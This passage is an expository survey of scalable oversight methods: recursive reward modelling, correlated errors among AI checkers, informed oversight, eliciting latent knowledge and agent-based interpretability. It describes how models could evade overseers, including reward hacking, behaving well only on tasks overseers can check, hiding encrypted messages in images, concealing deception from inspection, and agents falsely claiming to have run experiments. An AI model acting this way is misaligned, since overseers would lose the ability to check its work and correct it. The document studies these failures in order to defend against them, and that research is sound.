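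There may also be failures that no assistant can find. For example, an opponent in a debate who wants to refute the claim that a large number is prime would have to produce a divisor, which can be extremely difficult. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike replies that this case is manageable because people can understand how statistical tests for primes work and accept their results as evidence. Where no such test exists, he would have the assistant point out that evidence is missing and the overseer discard the work. If overseers applied this rule to interpretability, they would reject any model that nobody can show to be honest, even if it is honest. He accepts that the rule's drawbacks could be substantial.

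### The argument for trusting the last agent

After several rounds, the overseer depends on assistants whose work no person could judge alone. Leike and colleagues argue that these assistants can still be trusted, using reasoning modelled on proof by induction. Such a proof shows that a statement is true of the number 1, and that whenever it is true of one number, it is true of the next. In their argument, A₁ is trustworthy because the overseer could judge its work directly. If Aₖ₋₁ is trustworthy, its help allows the overseer to judge Aₖ correctly, and training on those judgements makes Aₖ trustworthy too.

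The inductive argument for recursive reward modelling holds only if each evaluation covers everything that matters and errors stay small as levels are added. Mathematical induction fully preserves the truth of a statement at every step, but when agents are only approximately trustworthy, some of that trustworthiness may be lost at each level.

The first requirement is that the overseer split the evaluation into a complete list of parts. The overseer gives some of these parts to the assistant and combines the results, so training does not control anything the list omits. Suppose the assistants helping to judge the novel cover plot, grammar, characters and prose. A₂ could score well on all four by copying long passages from an existing book, because nobody checks for originality. Leike and colleagues suggest that one agent could propose the list and another could point out omissions, or that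 later results in the real world could reveal what was missing.

The critic's job may be the harder one. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that language models are better at judging a given answer than at listing all the acceptable answers, and that their lists omit items without any sign of a gap. A critic that looks for missing parts has to think of them itself. This is harder for a model's internals than for a novel, because nobody has a settled list of what to look for in a model.

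The second requirement concerns errors, and some simple arithmetic shows why it matters. Assume that at each level there is a 5% chance that bad help leads the overseer to train a seriously flawed agent, and that this chance is independent of the other levels. The probability that every level is sound is then:

- after one level, 0.95, or 95%
- after five levels, 0.95⁵, or about 77%
- after ten levels, 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%

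The 5% is illustrative, and the real figure could be better or worse. A later assistant might notice an earlier mistake, but reward hacking can turn a small mistake in a reward model into a large one. Leike and colleagues show an example from Atari games in which researchers stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's score according to the reward model kept rising while its actual score in the game collapsed. Their remedy is to keep collecting judgements during training, so that the overseer can correct the reward model when an agent starts to exploit it.

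The error rate may also grow from level to level. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of oversight in four games: the party game Mafia, debate, finding backdoors in code, and war games. In all four, oversight succeeded less often as the overseen system became stronger. In his talk, Leike also worries that a model might recognise when a task is too hard for its current overseers to check, and behave well only on the tasks they can check.

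### A partial trial on whole books

The closest large experiment to either 2018 scheme summarised novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3, an early large language model, on books averaging over 100,000 words. A fixed program cut each book into passages, which the model summarised. The program then joined several summaries, typically 10 to 13, and the model summarised the result. These two steps were repeated until one summary covered the whole book.

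At every level, people wrote example summaries or chose the better of two, and a reward model learned from the choices. At the higher levels, they compared the model's output with the lower-level summaries it was given, so they never had to read the book. Wu and colleagues call their method a form of recursive reward modelling because the lower-level summaries help a person judge the higher-level ones. They also call it a form of iterated amplification, but with a fixed decomposition. A single model wrote the summaries at all levels, and the researchers did not train it to go directly from a book to its summary.

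Wu and colleagues estimate that, without this help, collecting the same data from people who had read each book would have cost more than 50 times as much per example. The experiment also gives some direct support for the idea that judging work is easier than producing it, because people compared two summaries of a passage in about a third of the time it took them to write one.

To test the result, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the summaries by the models and by the other reader. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and more than 15% scored five. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's summaries were significantly worse on average.

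Both weak points of the inductive argument appeared. Summaries of whole books received lower ratings than the model's work at any single level, which Wu and colleagues attribute to errors accumulating from one level to the next. Their instructions contributed to this, because people judged each summary only against its immediate input, so a faithful summary of a mistaken summary could earn full marks. Training on all the levels was also no better than training on an early part of each book, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before.

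Decomposition also caused mistakes. The model saw only a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* in which someone asks for a character's hand, and it reported a proposal of marriage. The rest of the chapter makes clear that this is an invitation to dance. Wu and colleagues also note that the final summary may miss information such as affection or resentment that builds up through many details, each too minor to include in a chapter summary. An assistant that summarised a model's activations layer by layer could lose a weak but widespread pattern in the same way.

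The structure does help an overseer who doubts a claim, because they can trace an isolated fact in a summary down through the levels to the original text. A report on a model's internals could allow the same check if every claim led back to a recorded measurement.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

Leike and colleagues hope that the training process can correct its own errors. They suggest using ensembles, in which several agents do the same job and the overseer combines their answers. They also suggest training some agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. How much this helps depends on whether the agents make different mistakes.

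Take two checkers that each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both miss a flaw 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of the time. If they have exactly the same blind spots, both miss it 10% of the time, and the second checker adds nothing. Between these extremes, the chance of a joint miss is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where p is the miss rate of each checker and ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a miss rate of 10% and a correlation of 0.5, the result is 5.5%.

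With the earlier 5% error rate, two independent checkers at every level would miss only 1% of serious errors. The chance that one gets through would fall from 5% to 0.05% at each level, and the chance that five levels are all sound would rise from 77% to about 99.8%. If the two checkers share all their blind spots, that chance is still about 97.5%. Both results assume that each checker catches nine out of ten of the assistant's mistakes. If the checkers also share the assistant's blind spots, they catch none of its mistakes and the chance stays at 77%.

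Several recent studies suggest that language models share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong on a multiple-choice question. Models agreed more when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, and when both were individually accurate. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on better assistants at each level, because their remaining errors may become harder for other models to catch. Part of the effect may not indicate a shared flaw, since accurate models could choose the same nearly correct answer.

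Different models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions about future events. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Removing questions whose answers the models might have seen in training left the figure almost unchanged at 0.78.

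Asking one model repeatedly helps even less. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough numerical estimates, and two answers from the same model had errors with a correlation of 0.906. The number of independent answers that n correlated answers are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

so 30 answers from one model are worth about 1.1. For answers from different models the correlation was 0.591, and by the same formula 30 of them would be worth about 1.7. Using different models is better than using copies, but neither comes close to 30 independent opinions. This study found no clear difference between models of the same family and other models, unlike the 2025 study, so it is uncertain how much an overseer gains by choosing checkers from several developers.

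Some apparent errors could be faults in the answer key. An audit of the numerical questions flagged 5.5% of them as possibly mislabelled, but removing these changed the models' shared error by only 5.3%. The cause of shared errors is less clear when models grade work against written criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a different kind of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. All the judges may have read the criteria too literally, or the human graders may have followed unwritten conventions. The data could not separate these causes.

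None of these studies measured mistakes about a model's internals, so their correlations cannot be used in the formula for two checkers. They are still evidence against assuming that the checkers' mistakes are independent, particularly since Leike and colleagues suggest that all the agents in their scheme could share weights or even be copies of one agent. If an assistant is a copy of its target model, whatever causes a flaw in the target may also keep the assistant from recognising it.

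### What assistance does for human judges

People check differently from models and may catch what models miss. Saunders and colleagues tested this on summaries with a known flaw, as part of the experiment in which critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws. The summaries came from a model, from people doing their best, or from people who had deliberately hidden a flaw. For each kind, some judges worked alone and others saw eight critiques written by the model.

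Judges who worked alone found the hidden flaw 27% of the time, and those with critiques found it 45% of the time. Assisted judges also made more criticisms, and the people who wrote the misleading summaries considered 71% of these valid, compared with 73% of the unaided ones. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. Assisted judges gave the model's summaries a lower average rating, 4.9 out of 7 instead of 5.6. Still, they missed the hidden flaw more often than they found it, and they edited only 15.3% of the model critiques they adopted.

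In his talk, Leike recommends this design as a general way to measure progress. Researchers insert a flaw into a realistic answer, show people either the original or the altered version, and compare how well they judge it with and without help. This provides a ground truth for tasks that otherwise lack one. An audience member objected that judges might learn to detect the alteration instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that this could be hard to avoid.

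*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) is a larger study of which kind of help works. People judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. Their majority vote was right on 80.6% of the 1,918 sentences, while an AI system that searched the web was right on 87.7%. The researchers ran the system 50 times on each sentence and used the agreement among its answers as a measure of confidence. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the system 60.5%. Using human votes for those sentences and the AI's verdicts for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

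To help people with the difficult sentences, the researchers then showed separate groups of about 72 people different combinations of the AI's search results, quoted evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. Only search results with quoted evidence produced a significant overall improvement. This combination raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI's own verdict was right. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0% with this help and 61.5% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

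Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to about 86% when the AI was right, but made people significantly worse than unaided judges when it was wrong. The two effects cancelled out. Asking for an explanation may therefore not make evaluation easy again, because an explanation that argues for a conclusion can persuade people of a wrong answer as well as a right one. The committees that judged safety-related tasks with AI help had the same trouble when the AI was wrong. This suggests that an assistant that reports on a model's internals should give the overseer the measurements before, or instead of, a verdict.

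Combining the AI's verdicts with votes from people who saw the evidence gave 91.3% accuracy, two points more than combining them with unaided votes. Some of that gain may have come from practice, because the unaided votes came from the first round of the study and many participants had practised since then. By a later round, individual accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% across all sentences. The benefit may also not last, since in that later round evidence no longer made a significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with verdicts and confidence scores reduced accuracy.

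Debate is another way to stop people from relying on a single explanation. Two models argue for different answers, and a judge decides between them. Jain and colleagues tried one round of argument, which neither helped nor harmed their participants. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. The paper also claims that the benefit carries over to related topics, but the p-value for that comparison was 1.0, so the data give no evidence for it. AI judges weaker than the debaters did not improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* is more favourable about AI judges when their decisions serve as training rewards. The value of debate therefore seems to depend on the judge and the task.

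In all these experiments, people judged summaries, factual claims or answers to questions. None asked them to judge an account of a model's internals, where the most successful kind of help would be harder to provide. The fact-checkers could read a quotation from a web page and decide for themselves what it meant, but most people can't understand a list of activations until someone interprets it. An overseer who asked only for the evidence would therefore still depend on the assistant's interpretation.

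## What an overseer must know about the model being judged

Paul Christiano uses the term "informed oversight" for the requirement that an overseer be able to work out all the information the target model has about how good its proposed action is. An overseer who relies on an assistant's interpretation needs that interpretation to include any such information that affects the verdict.

### Scores that the model cannot exploit

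Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, expresses the requirement in terms of scores. The target model takes an action y with true value U(y), and the overseer gives the action a score B(y). Training can only teach the model to raise B. This is as good as teaching it to raise U if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to the model, which means that the overseer can make mistakes as long as the model cannot predict when the score will be too high or too low.

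Christiano argues that iterated amplification needs informed oversight to be a good training method. When the model only copies an assisted person, that person usually understands why the answers should work. But copying may be less effective than reinforcement learning, so developers trying to keep up with competitors may instead reward the model for answers the assisted person rates highly. The model can then find answers the person would not have reached and may not understand.

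An overseer who rejects every proposal they don't understand will reject good ones too. Christiano gives the example of an AI that proposes a particle accelerator design and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. Further amplification might eventually let the overseer follow the argument, but by then the model may be making more sophisticated proposals.

An overseer who instead approves whatever seems to work can be misled. If a model that defends a computer network is rewarded whenever there is no sign of an attack, it can earn the reward by disabling whatever would reveal one. Both policies fail because the model has information about its action that the overseer lacks.

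### A story copied from an unknown book

Christiano's main example is plagiarism. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that learns from human novels and has to write original ones. The model might be much less intelligent than its overseer by most measures, but it could still copy a novel and reword it by a simple scheme so that a text search finds nothing. A person comparing the two books would easily see the resemblance, but the overseer does not know which book to compare.

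In the earlier example of a novel, the evaluation didn't penalize copying because nobody had included originality as a criterion. Here the overseer knows that originality matters but cannot judge it. An assistant that checks for originality helps only if it can find the book that was copied.

One remedy is to check at random and penalize heavily. In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders considers a model that writes critical essays using a library too large for the overseer to search. The overseer compares each essay with a few randomly chosen books and sets the penalty for copying in inverse proportion to the chance of catching it. If the library has a million books, the overseer checks 100, and the model copied from one, the chance of catching it is 1 in 10,000. If an undetected copy earns 8 points, a penalty of more than about 80,000 points makes the expected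 score for copying negative.

Saunders acknowledges that this works only if the model understands the penalty. Reinforcement learning trains a model on the rewards it actually receives, and a model that copied 1,000 essays would have about a 90% chance of never being caught. The penalty also distorts the choices of a model that is unsure whether it is copying. Such a model might write about an obscure blog post instead of Shakespeare, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident.

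Saunders suggests that the overseer could also check random locations in a record of the model's memory, made while the model was working. For a neural network, this would mean sampling its activations. But a small sample could miss information spread over many activations, and the overseer would still have to interpret the sampled ones.

### Why a cleverer overseer can still be ignorant

Arbital gives an example in which the problem from the plagiarism case arises without a library. A model solves a Sudoku puzzle that has many solutions and submits only some of the missing numbers. The overseer is better at Sudoku than the model but will probably find a different solution, so a mismatch does not show that the model's numbers are wrong. To judge them, the overseer needs the solution that the model found.

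In this case the model can supply the rest of its solution. Taylor and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a model draws pictures of cats and must not hide messages in them. The last binary digit of each colour value has almost no visible effect, and in a picture without a message these digits would be random. A dishonest model could replace them with a message encrypted for an outside recipient. Without the recipient's private key, the encrypted message also looks random, so any overseer, however intelligent, has to give both pictures the same score. A commenter on Arbital's page notes that, unlike in the Sudoku case, no short proof could show that a picture is free of hidden messages, although one could show that it contains a message.

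Taylor and colleagues discuss Christiano's suggestion that the model submit a report with each action. If the model writes a story, the report could list the works that the story copies or refers to. It is unclear what a report should contain in general, because a list of works would not reveal a message hidden in the story, and neither that list nor a report on hidden messages would reveal an offence that nobody had thought of.

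An honest report can also lower the model's score. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, identifies this as a problem for any scheme that adds a reward for informative explanations to the reward for the action. Suppose an original story earns 5 points, a copied story earns 8 if the overseer doesn't notice, and a copied story with an honest report earns 2 plus a bonus for the report. The model scores highest by copying and saying nothing if the bonus is 4, and by copying and reporting it if the bonus is 7. If original stories earn no bonus because there is no copying to report, then writing one is never the best choice, whatever the size of the bonus.

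The overseer could also watch how the model produces its action. If the model consults books in an external database while it writes, a log will show which ones it opened. If it memorised the books during training, the log will be empty and the evidence will be in its weights and activations. Arbital notes that access to the model's thought process would in principle give the overseer all the information the model has, but the overseer would need to understand how the model works to use it. This approach to informed oversight therefore depends on interpretability when the knowledge the overseer lacks is inside the model.

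### Ascription universality

Christiano proposed ascription universality as a more precise account of what it would mean for an overseer to know enough. Roughly, an overseer is universal with respect to a group of models if an observer would trust the overseer's answers over any beliefs that could reasonably be ascribed to those models.

The observer can find out what the overseer believes by asking. The target model might not answer honestly, or might not answer questions at all, so the observer can use any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to it. A chess program's moves may show that it expects a certain line of play to lose. A program that outputs 1 for a prime number, and would have output 0 had the number not been prime, can be said to know that the number is prime. But the method must not itself supply the knowledge it ascribes to the model. For example, a program that answers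 "yes" to every question does not know a difficult theorem just because "yes" is the right answer.

The next step compares the two sets of beliefs. Let 𝔼 stand for the observer's expectations, 𝔼₁ for the overseer's and 𝔼₂ for those ascribed to the target model. The overseer's beliefs dominate the model's if

𝔼[X | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)] = 𝔼[𝔼₁[X] | Φ(𝔼₁, 𝔼₂)]

for every quantity X with a limited range and every suitably simple fact Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the observer learns about what the overseer and the model believe, the observer's best estimate of X is the estimate they expect the overseer to give.

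In the copied story example, let X be 1 if the story is copied and 0 otherwise. Suppose the observer learns that the overseer puts the chance of copying at 5%, while the model's internals imply 99%. The equation requires the observer to answer 5%. That would be foolish if the overseer had never looked for the book, so an uninformed overseer fails the test. It could be sensible if the overseer had already examined the model's internals and found that what looked like a memory of the book was only a passing allusion to it.

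If the condition holds, we can argue for trusting the overseer's rewards as follows. Suppose the model always chooses the action with the higher reward, and the overseer sets each reward to the value they expect the action to have. Then when the model chooses one action over another, the overseer expects the chosen action to be better. The observer trusts the overseer's expectation over the model's, so the observer also expects the chosen action to be better. This argument applies only to situations like those in training, because the model may no longer choose the action with the higher reward on unfamiliar inputs.

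No fixed overseer could satisfy the condition for every model, because there could always be a more sophisticated model. Christiano therefore lets the overseer's capabilities grow with the model's. In practical versions of the idea, the overseer can also use the model as a hint, by consulting its training data or applying interpretability methods to it. Christiano did not expect any of the practical versions he listed to be universal without further ideas.

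One of Christiano's examples shows why access to the internals may not be enough. A model might predict what will happen in a room by simulating every atom in it. If two people are in the room, the simulation contains facts about what they are doing, but nothing in it is labelled as a person. The overseer has to find a rule that connects atoms to people, much as an interpretability researcher has to connect activations to concepts. He hoped that finding this rule would not be much harder than finding the simulation. He was more worried about methods of reasoning that predict well but have no explanation a person could follow.

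The definition also has limits. It depends on the observer, since someone who knows a relevant fact that the overseer lacks has no reason to defer to the overseer. It also concerns what the observer expects, so a model that gets lucky could still fool an overseer that meets the condition. The condition needs to cover the training process as well as the finished model, because training might leave a model with a fixed harmful response to some rare input, and nobody could reasonably ascribe a harmful plan to that response.

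### How much of the model the overseer has to understand

In an online discussion of informed oversight, one participant suggested that the overseer would only have to understand the model well enough to make sure that it was not doing something malign. Christiano replied that the overseer has to understand what facts the model knows, whether or not they have anything to do with malign behaviour, but that this is still less than fully understanding what the model is doing.

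In the case of the copied story, the overseer needs to know that the model is reproducing a particular book, and perhaps which one. They can do without most of the details of how the network stores the book, chooses synonyms and keeps the grammar correct. The model may copy simply because copying earned high scores in training, without any plan to deceive, so a search for malign reasoning could miss the copying.

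The discussion also raised a more general problem with looking only for malign reasoning. Training favours whatever earns a high reward, so it might favour a line of thought that happens to trigger a mistake in the overseer's evaluation, even if the thought has nothing to do with the overseer. An inspector looking for an intention to exploit the evaluation would miss this line of thought, because it involves no such intention.

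An overseer might be able to meet the weaker requirement. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, suggests checking for a simple property that rules out deception instead of searching for deception directly. His main candidate is myopia. A myopic model chooses its output by a fixed standard, such as how closely it matches what an assisted person would say, and not for the output's consequences, so it would not deceive anyone to bring about an outcome. Verifying myopia could be much easier than listing everything a model knows, although Hubinger does not show that current methods can verify it.

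The two requirements seem to suit different uses of the overseer's judgement. Knowing that a model has a property such as myopia may be enough to decide whether it is safe to keep training, but an overseer who has to score the model's stories needs the relevant facts, because even a perfectly myopic model can submit a copied story. Christiano's position also has a difficulty, since it depends on what it means for a model to know a fact, and he considered his own account of this informal and preliminary.

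### Adding inspection to the training schemes

Hubinger compares ways of combining a training scheme with a check on what the model has learned. He distinguishes outer alignment, which is whether people would like a model that really pursued the training objective, from inner alignment, which is whether training produces a model that does pursue it. A reward that favours copied stories is a failure of outer alignment, while a model that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to do something else is a failure of inner alignment. In the combined proposals, amplification or recursive reward modelling supplies the objective, and transparency tools (Hubinger's term for interpretability methods) help to check the model.

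One of his proposals combines iterated amplification with intermittent oversight. It works as follows:

1. The current model, M, trains to imitate the answers of a person who has its help.
2. When the developers update the version of M that helps the person, M has a new and more capable system to imitate.
3. At each of these updates, the person inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. They have help from a previous version of M, and they use transparency tools and inputs designed to make the model fail.
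4. If they find a serious problem, the developers try to fix it or change their approach. Otherwise training continues.

Because an inspection accompanies every update, the assisted overseer is always at least as capable as any system that M has learned to imitate. But M may still be more capable than the overseer, because it may find a more compact way to do what the assisted person does and become stronger than the system it copies. Hubinger thinks this has to happen for the method to be economically competitive. Even a stronger overseer could miss deception if hiding it is easier than finding it, and he expects the relative difficulty to depend heavily on the quality of the transparency tools.

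Hubinger wants inspections to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it appears, since a model that is already deceptive may try to conceal it. If an inspection fails, the developers can search the saved versions for where the problem began. If the fault persists once it has appeared, they can check the middle version, discard half the range and repeat, which takes about ten inspections for 1,000 versions. But a training process that produces models too opaque to inspect might never pass the check.

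A variant called relaxed adversarial training adds the overseer's estimate of the risk of catastrophe to the training signal. The aim is to steer the model away from deception throughout training instead of looking for it afterwards. However, training on an interpretability signal can make that signal less reliable.

Hubinger's version of recursive reward modelling uses the same kind of check. He treats the successive agents as versions of one model, M₀, M₁ and M₂:

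1. A person judges M₁ with help from M₀, and these judgements train M₁ through a reward model.
2. The assisted person also assesses whether M₁ or the reward model shows signs of deceptive or catastrophic behaviour. These assessments can feed into training, or they can serve as periodic inspections.
3. M₁ then helps the person to judge and inspect M₂.

Leike and colleagues treated an overseer's feedback on an agent's internal reasoning as optional. Hubinger makes inspection a regular part of the scheme and applies it to the reward model as well as the agent. He also discusses a simpler proposal in which a person inspects both without the help that a model provides in the recursive version.

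It is uncertain whether inspection would work better with recursive reward modelling than with amplification. Reward modelling might train assistants that are better at using transparency tools, but it might also be more likely than imitation to produce deceptive models. Checking for myopia is harder because a model that earns its reward over a whole task has to consider how each step will affect later ones. The overseer could at most check that the model does not plan beyond the task, which Hubinger suspects would be significantly harder to verify than myopia about single steps.

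Hubinger raises another difficulty when discussing debate, and it also affects assistants in both amplification and recursive reward modelling. To learn to recognise deception inside a model, an assistant would seem to need examples of deceptive models, which someone would have to create. Hubinger supports his comparison with arguments, not experiments, and he says that he chose which versions of the proposals to analyse and that their original proponents might not endorse them.

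### Knowledge that stays inside the model

Using versions of M to inspect M is attractive for informed oversight because the assistant probably has knowledge that the person lacks. If M memorised a book during training, for example, a copy of M probably did too. But an assistant can leave relevant knowledge out of its answers, as the experiments with critiques of summaries suggested, so the overseer needs a way to make it report that knowledge.

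Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and people watch it through a camera. A model predicts what the camera will show after each possible action. Some actions would let a thief take the diamond but leave the camera showing a picture of it. The model may represent the theft internally, because it needs to in order to predict what happens. People who see only the predicted video would think the diamond was safe.

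People can train a second model, the reporter, to read the first model's internals and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using simple cases where they can supply the correct answers. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. One would report the information in the first model's internals, while the other would predict what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers would match whenever people can tell what happened, but differ when the video misleads them, which is when the overseer needs the reporter most.

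One strategy in the report is to have AI systems improve people's understanding until the camera no longer fools them. Amplification and recursive reward modelling could both help. Assistants might help people discover how a theft could fool the camera, which would let them answer more of the difficult training questions correctly. If people's understanding caught up with the first model's, even a reporter that imitated their beliefs would give the right answers.

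The counterexample is that training may find useful knowledge more efficiently than people can through science, even with help from AI systems. The first model might then predict a theft by a method that nobody can reconstruct with reasonable effort. People would label the case incorrectly despite the help, and the reporter that imitates their beliefs would learn the same mistake.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu want a method that works in the worst case, so a plausible counterexample counts against the strategy even if it is unlikely. The strategy could still work for many real models. Christiano's work on universality also suggests a partial reply. People could use the model's internals as a hint instead of rediscovering its knowledge from nothing, and recognising an existing pattern may be easier than finding it independently. But they would still have to locate the pattern in those internals,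 just as the overseer who has every atom of the simulated room still has to find the people in it.

A more recent approach is to train the overseer's assistants specifically for oversight. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (Schwettmann, 2025), a talk on work at the research organisation Transluce, proposes specialised agents that learn from very large amounts of safety-relevant data so that they can keep pace with more capable models. Some of these agents learn which situations tend to make models fail. The goal is to measure how close a system is to failure in real use, not only how well it matches people's preferences. The tool Docent supports this by turning a vague description of a behaviour into specific criteria.

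This avoids part of the counterexample because the assistants also gain their knowledge through training, so people do not have to discover it first. But knowing where models tend to fail is different from having the information that a particular model has about a particular action. An agent of this kind might learn which requests tend to make models plagiarise and direct the overseer to the stories most worth checking. To judge any one of them, the overseer would still need the book it came from, or evidence from inside the model that it was copied.

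## AI agents that explain parts of a model

AI systems can do different amounts of the work of finding evidence inside a model and describing it. People can choose the procedure themselves and have a model write only the explanation. They can also let an agent design the experiments, or train a model to translate activations directly into sentences. Each option saves people more work than the one before but leaves them with less to check the explanation against.

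### A fixed procedure with a model as the writer

The best-known fixed procedure comes from *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, which Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe its two main roles in *Automated Interpretability*. A subject model contains the neuron, and an explainer model receives text labelled with the neuron's activation on each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.

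Bills and colleagues scored the explanation by having a model simulate the neuron. The model used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token. The score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means the predictions are no help.

Suppose a neuron has activations of 0, 0, 9, 3, 0 and 6 on the words "The old dog fetched a ball". A simulator given the explanation "dogs" might predict 10 for "dog" and 0 for everything else, which has a correlation of 0.77 with the real activations. Given "dogs and games of fetch", it might predict 10 for "dog", 5 for "fetched", 5 for "ball" and 0 for the rest, which raises the correlation to 0.97. The more specific explanation scores higher, so nobody has to choose between the two by judging which sounds better.

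GPT-4 wrote explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much older and smaller model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. Most scored poorly, as did explanations that people wrote, partly because many neurons have no single meaning.

Researchers now often explain features from sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and they score the explanations with simpler tests. In one common test, detection, a language model reads an explanation and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In another, fuzzing, the model judges whether the highlighted words in a text activate the feature. *Automating interpretability with agents* takes its baseline explanations from Delphi, a widely used pipeline.

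Researchers report detection as an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's picks that are correct with the share of activating texts it picked. Given five activating texts and five others, a model that picks four activating texts and one other scores 0.80. But a model that picks all ten because the explanation is too vague still scores 0.67, so a middling score can be weak evidence that an explanation is good.

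### Agents that design their own experiments

In a fixed procedure, the explainer cannot choose which texts it sees. If every text about dogs is also informal, it cannot determine whether a neuron responds to dogs or to informality. An agent could write a formal text about dogs and measure the neuron's response. MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, used this approach on vision models, generating and editing images to test what a neuron responded to.

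Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, built a similar system for language models called InterpAgent. A user might ask it for features related to Spanish. A supervising agent passes the request to two others. FeatureFinder looks for features that respond more strongly to one group of prompts than to the rest, and FeatureExplainer works out what a chosen feature responds to. Both can run Python code and standard interpretability software, and both store their results in a shared memory. FeatureExplainer works in a loop:

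1. It starts from one or more possible explanations, such as a label from a fixed procedure.
2. For each explanation, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not.
3. It runs the prompts through the target model and records the feature's activations.
4. It ranks the explanations on seven measures, including detection, fuzzing and the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts.
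5. It looks at where the explanations did badly, writes new ones and tests them, for up to about five rounds.

If several different explanations do equally well, the agent reports all of them and marks the feature as having more than one meaning.

Some of the agent's explanations are clearly better than single-pass labels. In one of Google's small Gemma 2 models, a single-pass label described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The agent found that the feature responded to informal French in discussions of those topics. For another feature, the agent could not decide between code and scientific writing, so it reported both.

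The overall figures are less convincing than they look. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report that a revised explanation ranked above the original for 79.2% of features when Gemini 2.5 Pro ran the loop, 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet (on only 60 features) and 63.5% with GPT-4o mini. But each original was ranked against up to four revisions. If five equally good explanations were ranked at random, one of the four revisions would come first 80% of the time. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to this, and GPT-4o mini's original explanation came first more often than it would by chance. The agent also revises explanations to improve their scores on the same measures later used to rank them, so some gains may only reflect a better fit to the tests.

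FeatureFinder's results don't have this problem, because they come from comparing activations directly. It proposes many candidates, and a language model keeps only 0.2% to 4% of them. The remaining features responded significantly more strongly to prompts from their own category than to random prompts, for five groups of languages and for Python code, mathematics and harmful content. In a different kind of model, FeatureFinder recovered neurons that other researchers had found by hand.

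Marin-Llobet and Ferrando also asked the system for a feature related to explosives. When they suppressed the feature it found, a Gemma model became less likely to refuse a dangerous request. The model still answered harmless questions normally and still refused an unrelated illicit request. This test is better evidence of what the feature does than a label, but the demonstration covers only a few prompts.

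A person using InterpAgent asks a question, supplies groups of labelled prompts and can read a log of every explanation, measurement and intervention. Other agents, such as Haklay and colleagues' agent for circuits, apply the same idea to larger parts of a model. The log matters because agents can misreport their own work. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about checking such research automatically, describes agents that claimed to have run ablation studies (experiments that remove a component to see what changes) when their code showed they had not.

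### Models trained to put activations into words

When someone uses a trained interpreter, it receives activations and returns a description without running any experiments. The probes described earlier are a simple version, since each one learns to report a single property. *Why I'm excited about meta-models for interpretability* argues for training much more complex models, such as language models, as interpreters.

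Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the most developed version so far. They work mainly at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from the target model:

1. The target model reads a text, and the researchers take its activations at one token, from one layer.
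2. The verbaliser, a copy of the target model, receives these activations in place of a word in its prompt and writes an explanation of a few short paragraphs.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that contains only the target's earlier layers, reads the explanation and tries to reproduce the activations.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to close reconstructions, while the reconstructor learns to make closer ones.

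If h is the original list of activations and ĥ is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstruction) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. At 0.7, the reconstruction has 30% of the error of guessing the mean.

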